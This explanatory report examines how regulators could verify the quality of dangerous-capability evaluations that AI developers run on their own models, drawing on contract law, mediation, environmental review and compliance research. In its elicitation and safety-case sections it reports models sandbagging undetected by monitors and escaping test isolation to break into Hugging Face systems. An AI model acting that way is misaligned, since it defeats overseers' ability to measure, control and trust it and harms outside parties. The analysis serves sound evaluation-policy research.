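# Verifying the quality of legally required AI evaluations that developers run on their own models

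## What an AI evaluation involves and who runs it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, together with the conclusion that testers draw from it. Some evaluations measure how well a model fixes software bugs, and others measure how often it refuses harmful requests. Most of the argument about safety is about dangerous-capability evaluations, in which testers try to find out whether a model could give real help to someone doing something harmful, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Developers need these tests because a model's abilities emerge during training and are not written into it by hand. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, "and sometimes not even then". Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, now require developers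 to evaluate their most capable models, and developers usually run these evaluations themselves.

Suppose a hypothetical developer must test whether its new model could help with cyberattacks. Its testers assemble 40 hard hacking tasks and agree that if the model solves at least 10, the company will delay the release until it has built stronger safeguards. The model solves two. The company files a short report stating that it tested the model on 40 expert-level tasks, made appropriate efforts to bring out the model's abilities, measured a 5% success rate against a 25% threshold, and concluded that the model gives attackers no serious help.

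Four specialists who spent six weeks trying everything they could think of to make the model succeed could file the same report, word for word, as one engineer who ran the tasks once, on default settings, in an afternoon, and neither would have to write anything plainly false.

### Choosing the harm, the tasks and the model

Going from the worry about cyberattacks to that report takes eight steps: choosing which harm to test for, picking tasks, choosing which version of the model to test, bringing out its abilities, setting the number of tries, scoring, comparing the score with a threshold, and deciding what to do.

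El Filali and Bedar, in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), treat choosing which harm to test for as a separate job, risk assessment, which determines what could go wrong, how bad it would be, and how much of that risk the organization will accept. "Cyberattack" is too vague to test. A careful team works with people who know how break-ins happen to specify who the attacker is, what that attacker can already do unaided, and which step the model would have to make easier, rather than starting from an available hacking benchmark and working back to a harm. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of testing its Astra model, the top cyber threshold ("Critical") is fairly specific. One way to meet it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human help. Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators might be able to show that they had covered the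 routes open to human criminals, but were much more doubtful about models acting on their own, which may notice openings that people miss.

Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they use stand-ins, such as simulated networks or puzzles with a hidden string of text to capture. A model's failure on a stand-in means little if the model could still carry out the real attack by another route, so the stand-in has to test something the attack requires. El Filali and Bedar note that a failure may also come from ambiguous instructions or broken test software, so a careful tester first has a human expert solve each task in the same setup.

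Old public tasks may also be in the model's training data. When Astra scored 100% on a public exploit-writing benchmark, OpenAI worried about this and built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It also had experts lead attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. Some task sets are too easy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in May 2026 that the newest models solved nearly all of its longest narrow hacking tasks, so the set could no longer measure the limits of their ability.

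Testers must also choose which version of a model to test. Developers train the models they sell to refuse harmful requests, so the version on sale may score low because it refuses, even if it has the ability being tested. Careful testers use a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the refusal training, and switch off the filters around it, while careless ones count refusals as failures. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) criticizes Meta for testing whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests without considering how cheaply further training removes the safeguards. Testing with reduced safeguards can itself be dangerous. OpenAI recounts in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it was running hacking tests this way, to see the full risk, when its models escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a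 platform for sharing AI models.

### How hard the testers try

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through prompting, tools, further training and repeated tries. The afternoon test and the six-week test differ most in elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which sensibly ties this effort to the resources of the attackers in the threat model, so that testers try as hard as those attackers could.

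One easily measured part of elicitation is how much computing a model may use before the tester stops it. Evaluators count this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per try. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI gives the example of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million, which would take it past the 25% threshold in the invented case. A run at the top budget cost around $10 on average, so five tries at each of the invented case's 40 tasks would cost about $2,000. Token costs are therefore a poor reason to keep the budget small, though six weeks of specialists' time would be a more serious expense.

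A larger token budget does not always improve a model's results. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models did nearly all their solving within 2.5 million tokens, and doubling the budget added almost nothing. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) that all six models levelled off within the usual budget on a set of medical conversations, but all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on hacking puzzles. A careful tester therefore plots success against budget to see whether the curve has flattened. If it is still climbing when the run stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI notes in *More compute, more capability*.

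Prompts and tools can matter just as much. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes cyber tests by Meta that other researchers redid with better elicitation, raising the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that. Even the six-week team may underestimate a model that holds back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing.

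The number of tries affects how likely an evaluation is to reveal an ability. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task on any single try, one try reveals the ability 20% of the time, five independent tries 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and twelve 93%. An attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked and try again, so the best of many tries is the fairer measure for hacking, even though it would overstate a model's everyday reliability. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, lists 12 tries per hacking challenge for OpenAI and 10 to 50 for Google DeepMind.

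### Scoring, thresholds and the decision

Software can grade a hacking puzzle by checking whether the model captured the hidden text. Open-ended answers need a human expert or another AI model as grader, and the scoring rule can change the result substantially. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers within a run and gave credit if any of them was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. In a November 2026 post, which Ryan summarized in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic advised developers to check AI graders against human experts and to report statistical uncertainty and test settings. Careful testers also read the transcripts of failed runs, because some failures are the tester's fault. Nineteen days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a set of health questions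 because it had misconfigured the test.

In the invented case, comparing a score with a threshold is simple arithmetic. Real thresholds are often written descriptions, like OpenAI's about well-defended systems, so somebody has to judge whether the scores and expert impressions together show that a model has crossed one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Reporting a close call this way is careful, whereas it is careless to leave the threshold vague until the scores are in and then find that the model falls below it.

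The last step is the decision, which is hardest when the evidence is inconclusive. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI tightened its safeguards while it kept testing, rather than treating the lack of proof of danger as proof of safety and releasing the model on schedule. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release, and planned to give a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities first.

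### What a null result is worth

In the invented case, the testers reported a null result, meaning they did not find the capability they were looking for. How reassuring this is depends on the test's sensitivity, the probability that it finds a dangerous capability when the model has it. Suppose that before any testing there was a 30% chance that the new model could do serious damage, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the six-week test has a sensitivity of 90%, a null result lowers that chance to about 4%. If the afternoon test has a sensitivity of 20%, a null result lowers it only to about 26%.

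Those sensitivities are invented, and nobody has good estimates for real evaluations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Readers could roughly guess a test's sensitivity if developers described their elicitation in detail, but often they don't. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation methods for five of the eight developers it assessed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, treats a capability claim without elicitation details as a claim about only the tested configuration. Similarly, *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, says a hacking score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

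Lawyers and economists would say that the afternoon team and the six-week team in the invented case performed the same act but that the substance of their work differed. The act is what a duty requires on its face, such as running an evaluation, filing a report or hiring an auditor. The substance is the quality of the work, which depends on the tests the developer chose, how hard its testers tried, and whether the conclusion follows.

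### Why developers test their own models

Much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. There are decent practical reasons for this, and *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, covers most of them. The developer already has access to the unreleased model, including the variant that does not refuse, and some elicitation methods need long trial and error on that particular model. Much of the expertise is in private companies, though governments know more about some weapons. Developers also fear that sharing a model before release will leak their methods to competitors. Speed is another reason. Astra went from "cannot rule out" to release in under a month, and an outsider starting from nothing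 would have struggled to keep up.

The same arrangement gives the developer a conflict of interest. A finding of danger can delay a product and add costly safeguards, while a null result lets the release go ahead. More elicitation can turn a null result into a finding of danger but will seldom do the reverse, so a company that wants a null result has a reason to stop early, and can do so without falsifying any data. Thurnherr and colleagues see this conflict in designing, running and interpreting the tests, and consider it worse where the results feed into regulation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date.

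None of this means that every company cheats. OpenAI's own tests put Astra in the class that led to a delay for the company, although impressive hacking skill also serves as advertising. But developers with no duty to publish can also decide whether anyone learns of their tests. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rest were tested privately or not at all.

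An audit differs from an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organizations behind them. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technology and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. In the invented case, the evaluator tests whether the model can hack, while the auditor checks whether the 5% is right, how the testers got it, and whether it supports the company's conclusion, and may rerun some of the tasks. Huo reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, amid questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

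## What a law can compel: the act, its quality and its result

A legislature that wants the hypothetical developer to test its model for hacking ability could order the company to run an evaluation and file the report. It could instead order the company to evaluate the model with reasonable care. Or it could leave testing out of the law and forbid the release of any model that gives attackers serious help.

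The law's wording determines what an enforcer must prove. Under a duty to file, the regulator checks whether a report arrived, so a team that tested for an afternoon passes as easily as one that tested for six weeks. To enforce a ban on releasing dangerous models, the regulator must show that the model is dangerous, so it has to run a good evaluation itself or wait for an attack. Only a duty of care treats the two teams differently. To prove a breach, the enforcer must establish what the testers did and what competent testers would have done, then persuade a court that the gap is wide enough to punish.

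### Obligations of means and obligations of result

In the early twentieth century, the French jurist René Demogue distinguished obligations of result (*obligations de résultat*) from obligations of means (*obligations de moyens*). Under an obligation of result, a person must bring about a specific outcome, as when a haulier agrees to deliver a crate to Lyon. Under an obligation of means, the person must only make a proper effort, so a surgeon who operates competently has met the obligation even if the patient dies. Crépeau (1990), in *Des obligations de diligence, de résultat et de garantie*, added a stricter obligation of guarantee, under which even an event that nobody could have prevented is no excuse.

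The distinction affects who has to prove what. Under *Article 1353 of the French Civil Code* (French Business Law), a person who demands performance must prove that the obligation exists, and a person who claims to have performed must prove that they did. Under *Article 1231-1 of the French Civil Code* (French Business Law), a debtor who has not performed pays damages unless the debtor proves that *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event, prevented performance. The owner of the crate therefore shows the contract and points out that no crate came, and the haulier has to explain why. The patient's family cannot rely on the death alone, because a patient can die despite perfect surgery. They have to prove that the surgeon fell short, usually from hospital records and another surgeon's testimony.

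The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, make the same distinction. According to UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, someone who owes best efforts must do what "a reasonable person of the same kind" would do in the same circumstances. When a contract is unclear about which duty applies, the factors UNILEX lists include the wording, the price, the risk normally involved in achieving the result, and how far the other party can influence performance.

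A duty to evaluate AI models is essentially an obligation of means, even if the statute sounds absolute, mainly because the outcome is uncertain. With tests of unknown sensitivity, a developer can no more promise to find every dangerous ability than a surgeon can promise that a patient will survive. A drafter can still turn parts of the duty into obligations of result, such as filing by a certain date, testing the helpful-only variant, allowing at least 12 tries per task and keeping every transcript. An inspector can answer yes or no to each of these. A team that spent only an afternoon testing would fail such a list, but a team that met every item with badly chosen tasks would pass.

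### Compulsory voting and the secret ballot

Other laws that compel an act have had similar limits, for different reasons. Australia made voting at federal elections compulsory in 1924. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Compulsory voting in Australia*, voters must turn up, have their names marked off, take the ballot paper to a booth, mark it, fold it and put it in the box, though many people believe that turning up and having their names marked off is enough.

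Australian officials can make people turn up to vote, but they can't check that each person marks the ballot. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Electoral Backgrounder*, officials list the people who appear not to have voted and, within three months, post each of them a notice asking them to give a good reason or pay a $20 penalty. A court can fine those who do neither. Officials rely on the mark beside each person's name to tell who turned up. The law also requires voters to mark the paper alone in a booth, but once the paper is in the box, nobody can trace a blank one to the person who left it blank.

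The law does not even require a sincere vote. In *O'Brien v Warden* (1981), Warden had arrived in Canberra a little over a week before a local election and knew nothing about any of the 24 candidates. A magistrate excused him for not voting, but Chief Justice Blackburn overturned the decision because, in his view, the law did not oblige a voter "to make a true expression of his preference". A voter can therefore comply by numbering the candidates from top to bottom without reading their names.

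Compulsory voting in Australia works fairly well. The National Library of Australia's *Elections and referendums* reports turnout of about 95%, with blank or badly completed ballots making up about 5% of votes cast, so roughly nine in ten enrolled voters cast a valid ballot. This is probably because a voter who has already queued can fill in the ballot in a minute and loses nothing by doing so. By contrast, a developer whose engineer has run the evaluation tasks on default settings still has the expensive part of the work to do, and doing it well may delay the product.

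### Court-ordered mediation

Judges have more control over litigants than an election office has over voters, but they also struggle to compel more than attendance. In England it was long doubtful whether a judge could even order parties to attend a process outside court. *Churchill v. Merthyr Tydfil County Borough Council* (2023) settled that question. A homeowner had sued a Welsh council over knotweed that he said had spread from its land, without first using the council's complaints procedure, and the council asked the court to pause the case. The Court of Appeal held that judges may order parties into such a process if the order preserves the essence of their right to a judicial hearing and is proportionate to the aim of settling the dispute fairly, quickly and at reasonable cost. It declined to set fixed principles for when judges should do so.

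The compulsory part is small because of the European precedents behind the decision. The Court of Appeal relied partly on a case about compulsory settlement attempts in Italy. The EU's top court had accepted them because, among other things, the outcome bound nobody, the procedure was free and caused no substantial delay, and the time limit for suing stopped running. In an older case, a Belgian prosecutor ordered a butcher to close his shop until the prosecution ended or he paid a fine. He paid, and the European Court of Human Rights held that he had given up his right to a hearing under unacceptable pressure. So a court can make people attend mediation partly because they stay free to leave without a deal. The Ministry of Justice's *Increasing the use of mediation in the civil justice system*, a UK proposal for small claims, likewise described the requirement as attendance at a free appointment.

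Two New York judges disagreed about what to do with a party that attends mediation and contributes nothing. The case arose from a company's bankruptcy and a utility bill of about $35,000. Wells Fargo sent a vice president with authority to settle for that amount, and a lawyer who kept repeating that the bank would pay nothing. The mediator, who had never reported anyone for bad faith before, reported the bank. Bankruptcy judge Morris's 2010 ruling, *In re A.T. Reynolds & Sons, Inc*, held that attending without actively participating falls short of good faith, and ordered the bank and its lawyers to pay the costs of the mediation.

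*In Re A.T. Reynolds & Sons, Inc* (Pauley, 2011) reversed that ruling on appeal. Morris had expected the bank to engage in "risk analysis", weighing its chance of losing. Pauley answered that people often do this privately, and that it is "difficult — if not impossible" to tell a party that refuses to consider a risk from one that considers it and concludes that it is zero. The vice president had testified that he and the lawyer did consider the bank's exposure and found it to be zero. Mediation is also confidential, so Morris had kept steering witnesses away from the details of the session, which excluded relevant facts but still let some confidential ones out.

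Pauley limited courts to what they can check from outside: whether the party attended, sent its memorandum beforehand, and brought someone with authority to settle. He left open whether a judge could go further where there was dishonesty or an intent to defraud. Bad faith is sometimes visible from outside, as in a Nebraska case he cited, where a court found it in a party that gave the other side five minutes to make a serious offer and would not let the mediator explain the offers that came. But he observed that courts had developed no clear standard for good faith, so confidentiality was only part of the problem.

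The bank's "zero" closely resembles a null result from an AI evaluation. In both cases, a party with an interest in the answer reports that it found nothing to worry about, and a party that never looked would report the same thing. The difference is that a banker's private weighing of risk leaves no trace, while an evaluation leaves transcripts, code and computing bills, and somebody else can still test the model.

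### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force in the US since 1970, requires federal agencies to publish a detailed study of environmental effects before they approve a major project that could do significant harm, but it does not dictate their decision. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Forest Service had studied a proposed ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court held that the Service did not need a finished plan for reducing the damage. The Court wrote that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", and that the Service could have approved the resort without violating the Act even if the entire herd would be lost.

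*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) was about how good the study has to be. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after a study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval, partly because the study had not sufficiently examined the extra drilling and refining that the line would bring. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how broadly and deeply to study a project's effects. It added that a flaw in a study need not undo the approval.

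Anyone can read the 3,600-page study, but Congress chose not to set a standard for the decision that the study informs. Judges review the study itself for reasonableness, though leniently, because the agency's specialists know more than they do. A law that made developers publish thorough evaluations, with no rule about what to do with the results, would work the same way. A company could release a model even if the published results showed that it had crossed its hacking threshold.

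### What hides the quality of an AI evaluation

Some of the work in an AI evaluation is deliberately kept secret. Developers guard their training methods, and a full account of how to get a model to produce an attack would help attackers. But a regulator can read a developer's confidential file without publishing it, whereas an official could not watch people vote without defeating the purpose of the secret ballot.

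The labor required matters more. Rerunning the hypothetical developer's tasks would take little work, but specialists would need weeks to judge whether the tasks were the right ones and whether better elicitation would have changed the score. A government would also have to find those specialists and get them access to the version of the model that does not refuse requests.

The lack of a standard is probably the biggest obstacle to enforcing the quality of an evaluation. Even with every transcript from the afternoon test, a judge would need to know how much effort was enough, and nobody has established how sensitivity rises with effort for the abilities that worry regulators. Some failures would be easy to condemn, such as counting refusals as proof that the model lacks an ability. But two honest experts could draw the line in different places between an afternoon of testing and six weeks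 of it. Research could supply a standard and money could pay for reviewers, so both problems can shrink, unlike the secrecy of the ballot, which is deliberate.

### Observable, verifiable and taken on trust

Economists distinguish observable facts from verifiable ones. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Oliver Hart and John Moore, 1988) builds a model on this difference. Both sides of a deal may see what happened and still be unable to prove it to a court, so they cannot write a contract that depends on it. Under a legal duty, a fact is observable if someone other than the party doing the work can see it, and verifiable if an enforcer can prove it well enough to support a penalty. A colleague may see that an engineer went home at five, and a government expert who reads the transcripts may be sure that the prompting was lazy, but neither observation supports a fine if a rival expert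 can testify that the same prompts were normal practice.

Outsiders often cannot observe effort, a problem economists call hidden action. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) analyses the case where an agent chooses how hard to work and a principal sees only an outcome that depends on both work and luck. The principal has to base rewards and penalties on that outcome. Holmström showed that an additional signal can improve the arrangement whenever it carries information about effort that the outcome does not.

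In the invented case, a regulator can learn little from the outcome. Under the earlier figures, the model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, the careful test has a sensitivity of 90% and the careless one 20%, and neither gives false alarms. A careful team then reports a null result 73% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), and a careless team 94% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8). If a regulator starts out thinking that careful and careless work are equally likely, a null result should raise its estimate of the chance of carelessness from 50% to only about 56% (0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.73)), and no court would punish anyone on that basis.

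Now suppose the regulator also has a trustworthy log showing one try per task, and that 90% of careless teams but only 5% of careful ones would work that way. The chance of carelessness rises to about 96%. These percentages are invented too, but under most plausible guesses the log would be much stronger evidence than the result. It would be weaker evidence once developers knew that tries were being counted and began padding the number, a form of cosmetic compliance.

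*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) describes qualities that a buyer cannot judge even after buying, and economists now call goods with such qualities credence goods. One of the paper's examples is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased. The public and most regulators have much the same difficulty judging a null result from an AI evaluation. If nothing bad follows a release, the model may have been harmless, or it may have been dangerous and nobody misused it. An attack would not prove that the evaluation was careless either, because even the six-week test misses one dangerous model in ten.

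Darby and Karni wrote about sellers who both diagnose a problem and sell the repair, and are therefore tempted to sell too much of it. A developer also decides how much testing its model needs and then supplies the testing, but because it pays for the testing itself, it is tempted to do too little. Outside researchers sometimes expose a weak test by redoing it, as they did with Meta's cyber tests, so an evaluation is a credence good mainly for people who lack the model or the skill to test it.

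### Why regulators make firms assess themselves

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains why regulators put companies in charge of their own assessments even though the quality of those assessments is hard to verify. A regulator can prescribe the equipment or steps that firms must use, which works when firms are similar and their methods are stable. It can also limit the outcome, such as a level of pollution, which works when the outcome is easy to measure. When neither condition holds, the regulator can still require each firm to analyse its own hazards, plan how to control them and keep records, which the paper calls management-based regulation. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) compares this approach to the planning duties that the National Environmental Policy Act put on government agencies.

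In the 1990s, for example, US regulators adopted a food safety system called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), under which each processor identifies its own hazards, sets limits at the steps where it can control them, and documents what it does. They did this because inspectors could not detect microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses, and laboratory results could arrive after perishable food had to ship. Firms also varied so much that, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), no two juice processors used the same ingredients, technique and building.

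AI evaluation mandates fit both conditions. A regulator cannot write the right test into law, because tasks become outdated and good elicitation changes with each model. A regulator also cannot wait to measure the outcome, because it is a rare and possibly enormous attack. Regulators faced the same difficulty with chemical plants and responded similarly, by requiring hazard analysis.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) make a similar argument for AI in general, adding that some harmful outputs may be "practically impossible for any outside regulator to monitor". They see the EU AI Act's requirement for continuous risk management of high-risk systems as this type of regulation. They make an exception for narrow uses such as AI-assisted braking systems, which can take the same test as any other brakes.

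Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a regulator could examine each testing plan in advance. By contrast, the US chemical safety rules that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 sites under one agency and 15,000 under another. Canada approved fish processors' plans before they took effect, while the FDA, which had fewer resources, checked plans afterwards.

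Coglianese and Lazer also worked out when a planning mandate changes what a firm does. A firm will plan and act without a mandate if it expects to gain more from acting on what it finds than the planning costs, and acting does turn out to bring a gain. If it expects to gain less than the planning costs, but acting would in fact bring a gain, the regulator only has to force the planning. Massachusetts took this approach with toxic chemicals, requiring firms to plan how to reduce their use but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. If the firm expects to gain less than the planning costs and acting would bring a loss, the regulator must enforce both the planning and the follow-through. Coglianese and Lazer thought this was probably the most common situation.

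Testing for dangerous capabilities usually belongs in that most demanding category. It costs money, and a finding of danger can cost far more. An example from Coglianese and Lazer shows how forcing a firm to act on what it finds can discourage it from planning. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that saves the firm $1 million. The expected gain, E(M), is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that the regulator will make the firm fix for $2 million, E(M) falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not plan. Similarly, a strict rule against releasing dangerous models gives a developer a reason to test badly, unless somebody can judge the testing.

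Food regulators found it hard to judge quality. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in meat and poultry plants continuously, but they could only check whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had an incomplete hazard analysis. The FDA inspected fish processors once a year, and about half the time the production line it had picked was not running, so its inspectors read the paperwork instead.

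Food still seems to have become safer. Salmonella in the meat and poultry that the department sampled fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven major bacteria fell 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the declines. Besides relying on plans, the department set its own limits for Salmonella and E. coli and tested samples against them, much as a government institute could run its own tests on a developer's model.

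A regulator must also decide how precisely to specify the planning it requires. Massachusetts asked firms for "a good faith and reasonable effort", which is about as hard to disprove as the "appropriate efforts" in the hypothetical developer's report. The Environmental Protection Agency's chemical rules instead list eight things that operating procedures must cover. An inspector can check each one, but firms have less room to adapt.

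The FDA's approach to HACCP plans falls in between. Its detailed guidance is not binding, but a processor that uses other controls must show scientifically that they are adequate. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that gave its model fewer tries than the guidance recommended would have to show that its test was just as sensitive. That would put the regulator closer to the position of the crate's owner, who does not have to prove what the haulier did wrong.

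## The argument that a mandate secures only the act

According to one pessimistic argument, a mandate can make developers run evaluations but can't ensure that they run them well. An enforcer can hold a developer to a duty only as far as it can prove a breach, and shallow work is hard to prove because it leaves much the same visible evidence as thorough work. Developers also have a reason to do shallow work, because they gain from mild results.

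The conclusion follows if all three premises are completely true, but each is true only up to a point. How much quality a mandate can secure is therefore partly a quantitative question.

### How far a court can enforce effort

The best support for the premise about proof comes from contract theory. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) sets out the usual view among economists before attacking it. On that view, some facts, such as how hard a person worked out of the court's sight, would cost more to prove at trial than the incentive they support is worth. One scholar the paper cites concluded that courts will accept any effort above zero from a party that promised its "best efforts", which would include one engineer's afternoon of testing in the invented case.

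Scott and Triantis reply that businesses often put phrases like "best efforts" into their contracts, which would be strange if courts could do nothing with them. In a lawsuit, each side presents its own evidence at its own expense, whereas economists tend to imagine a court that investigates the facts itself. If the contract asks for reasonable care, the party that owed it first proposes a set of activities that would count as reasonable care, then brings evidence that it performed them. Scott and Triantis call these activities proxies. A contract can name its proxy in advance, such as a widget's weight of ten pounds, or it can require "merchantable quality" and leave the court to choose the proxies later, of which weight may be one. The vague contract is cheaper to write and more expensive to enforce, but the parties pay for enforcement only if they have a dispute they can't settle. Verifying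 effort is therefore a question of cost, and some kinds of effort cost much less to verify than others.

So in the invented case, an enforcer could ask whether the engineer tested the version of the model that does not refuse, whether the score was still rising when the token budget ran out, and whether anybody read the transcripts of the failed runs. It would not need to prove how sensitive the afternoon test was, which is far harder.

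Quality is still harder to prove for AI than for widgets. A judge deciding whether a widget is merchantable can look at the market and hear from other merchants. Only a few companies test the most advanced AI models, so a judge has no comparable market to consult. Scott and Triantis were also writing about businesses that choose their own terms. They were less confident that legislatures and agencies, which have to bargain collectively, would choose well between precise and vague wording.

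A court could probably punish a developer that tested its model for only an afternoon. Punishing one whose team worked for ten days and stopped while the score was still rising slowly would be much harder, and a developer that wants a low score only has to do work of about that standard.

### Telling careful work from an imitation

In 1991, the US Sentencing Commission adopted guidelines for punishing organizations that reward companies for having an "effective" program to prevent and detect crime. The court multiplies a convicted company's base fine by a number between 0.05 and 4, and such a program can cut the fine by up to 60%. The program must include, among other things, a written code of conduct, training, monitoring, and a way for employees to report violations safely. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that the signs of an effective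 program are "easily mimicked" and that courts and regulators have trouble telling whether a program works, especially after the fact. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore set up the code, training and reporting system without changing its conduct.

In certain harassment cases, an American employer can defend itself partly by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment. The Supreme Court never said that a written policy was enough by itself, but Krawiec found that some lower courts treated policies and complaint procedures as sufficient proof of care. One appeals court ruled for an employer that had a policy, a two-hour training session, and a complaint procedure that the plaintiff had not used.

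Krawiec found only three large studies of whether programs like those in the guidelines reduce lawbreaking, and none showed that they did. In the most recent, McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers compared companies' programs with their violations of workplace safety law. The programs made no difference to lawbreaking overall, and companies with more of the recommended features had more willful and repeated violations, the kind that managers are most likely to know about. The researchers suspected that the programs were for show. The violations could also have come first, since a company with a bad safety record has more reason to set up a program. Three studies are thin evidence, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the programs work.

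An AI evaluation report can have signs of quality that are easy to copy, such as a large number of tasks, a named threshold and a paragraph about elicitation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes standards for documenting safety work, acknowledges that well-resourced organizations may produce "convincing but hollow compliance artefacts". It proposes adversarial checking and a public channel where any researcher can report an error, so that hollow work becomes visible and damages its authors' reputations. The paper calls this the realistic target and does not claim that it guarantees good work.

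In *Organizational Misconduct* (2005), Krawiec restated the argument and urged courts to hold companies strictly liable for corporate crime whether or not they had a compliance program. In the published reply, *In Defense of Imperfect Compliance Programs* (2005), Aviram did not dispute that courts are bad at grading programs, but thought that judges and regulators could recognize one that does nothing at all. A company that wants credit must then make its program work at least partly. If that program blocks the most conspicuous and most profitable misconduct, the rest may no longer be worth the risk.

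This partly applies to AI. If a regulator can recognize an absurd evaluation, every developer has to run a better one. But Aviram's hope depends on the passable program stopping the worst misconduct first, and a passable evaluation may not find the worst hazards first, because the hardest attacks probably need the longest runs and the best prompts, which a passable evaluation leaves out.

Aviram also argued that a program can be useful even if it doesn't work, because people overestimate vivid risks such as corporate fraud and reassurance brings their fears closer to the facts. Aviram accepted that too much reassurance does harm, since people then expose themselves to more risk than they would choose. Nobody knows the true risk from dangerous AI capabilities well enough to say whether the public overestimates or underestimates it, so reassurance from an uninformative test is hard to count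 as a benefit.

A better objection to the premise about visible traces is that specialists can see a lot in a detailed document. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured written argument, that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while evading oversight. The reviewers wrote three counter-cases against important parts of the argument. In one, they argued that DeepMind's evaluations had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They added that the tests of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, covered a narrow range and that the tests of stealth were less independent of one another than their number suggested.

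So there was evidence of that evaluation's quality, but DeepMind had written down enough for outsiders to argue with. The reviewers could have done little with the one-paragraph report in the invented case. It's also unclear whether a regulator could have fined anyone for what they found. The reviewers held that no test of a model's outward behavior can by itself justify such a high-stakes decision, and this criticism of the method applies however hard the testers try.

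### What a developer gains and loses by knowing

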